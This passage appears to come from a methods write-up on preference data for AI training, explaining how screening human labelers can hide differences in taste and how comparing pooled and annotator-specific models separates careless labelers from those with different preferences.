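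This finding also matters for tests on unscreened labelers. Suppose all the screened labelers weigh brevity against accuracy the same way. The model could then combine the two into one feature, and no choice of weights could describe a person who cares about accuracy but not brevity. If a developer learned the features from screened labelers, froze them and fitted weights to unscreened labelers, the developer might find no gain and wrongly conclude that the unscreened labelers were careless.

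The developer should therefore fit pooled and annotator-specific models separately to screened and unscreened labelers, using the same number of people and the same comparisons in each group. If giving the annotator-specific model true labeler identities instead of shuffled ones improves accuracy by 1 point for screened labelers but 5 points for unscreened ones, the screen probably removed people with different tastes. If the improvement is 1 point in both groups and a pooled model trained on unscreened labelers predicts them poorly, carelessness is more likely, though there may also be too little data to detect their tastes. If that pooled model predicts them well but one trained on screened labelers doesn't, the unscreened labelers share a preference that the screen selected against.
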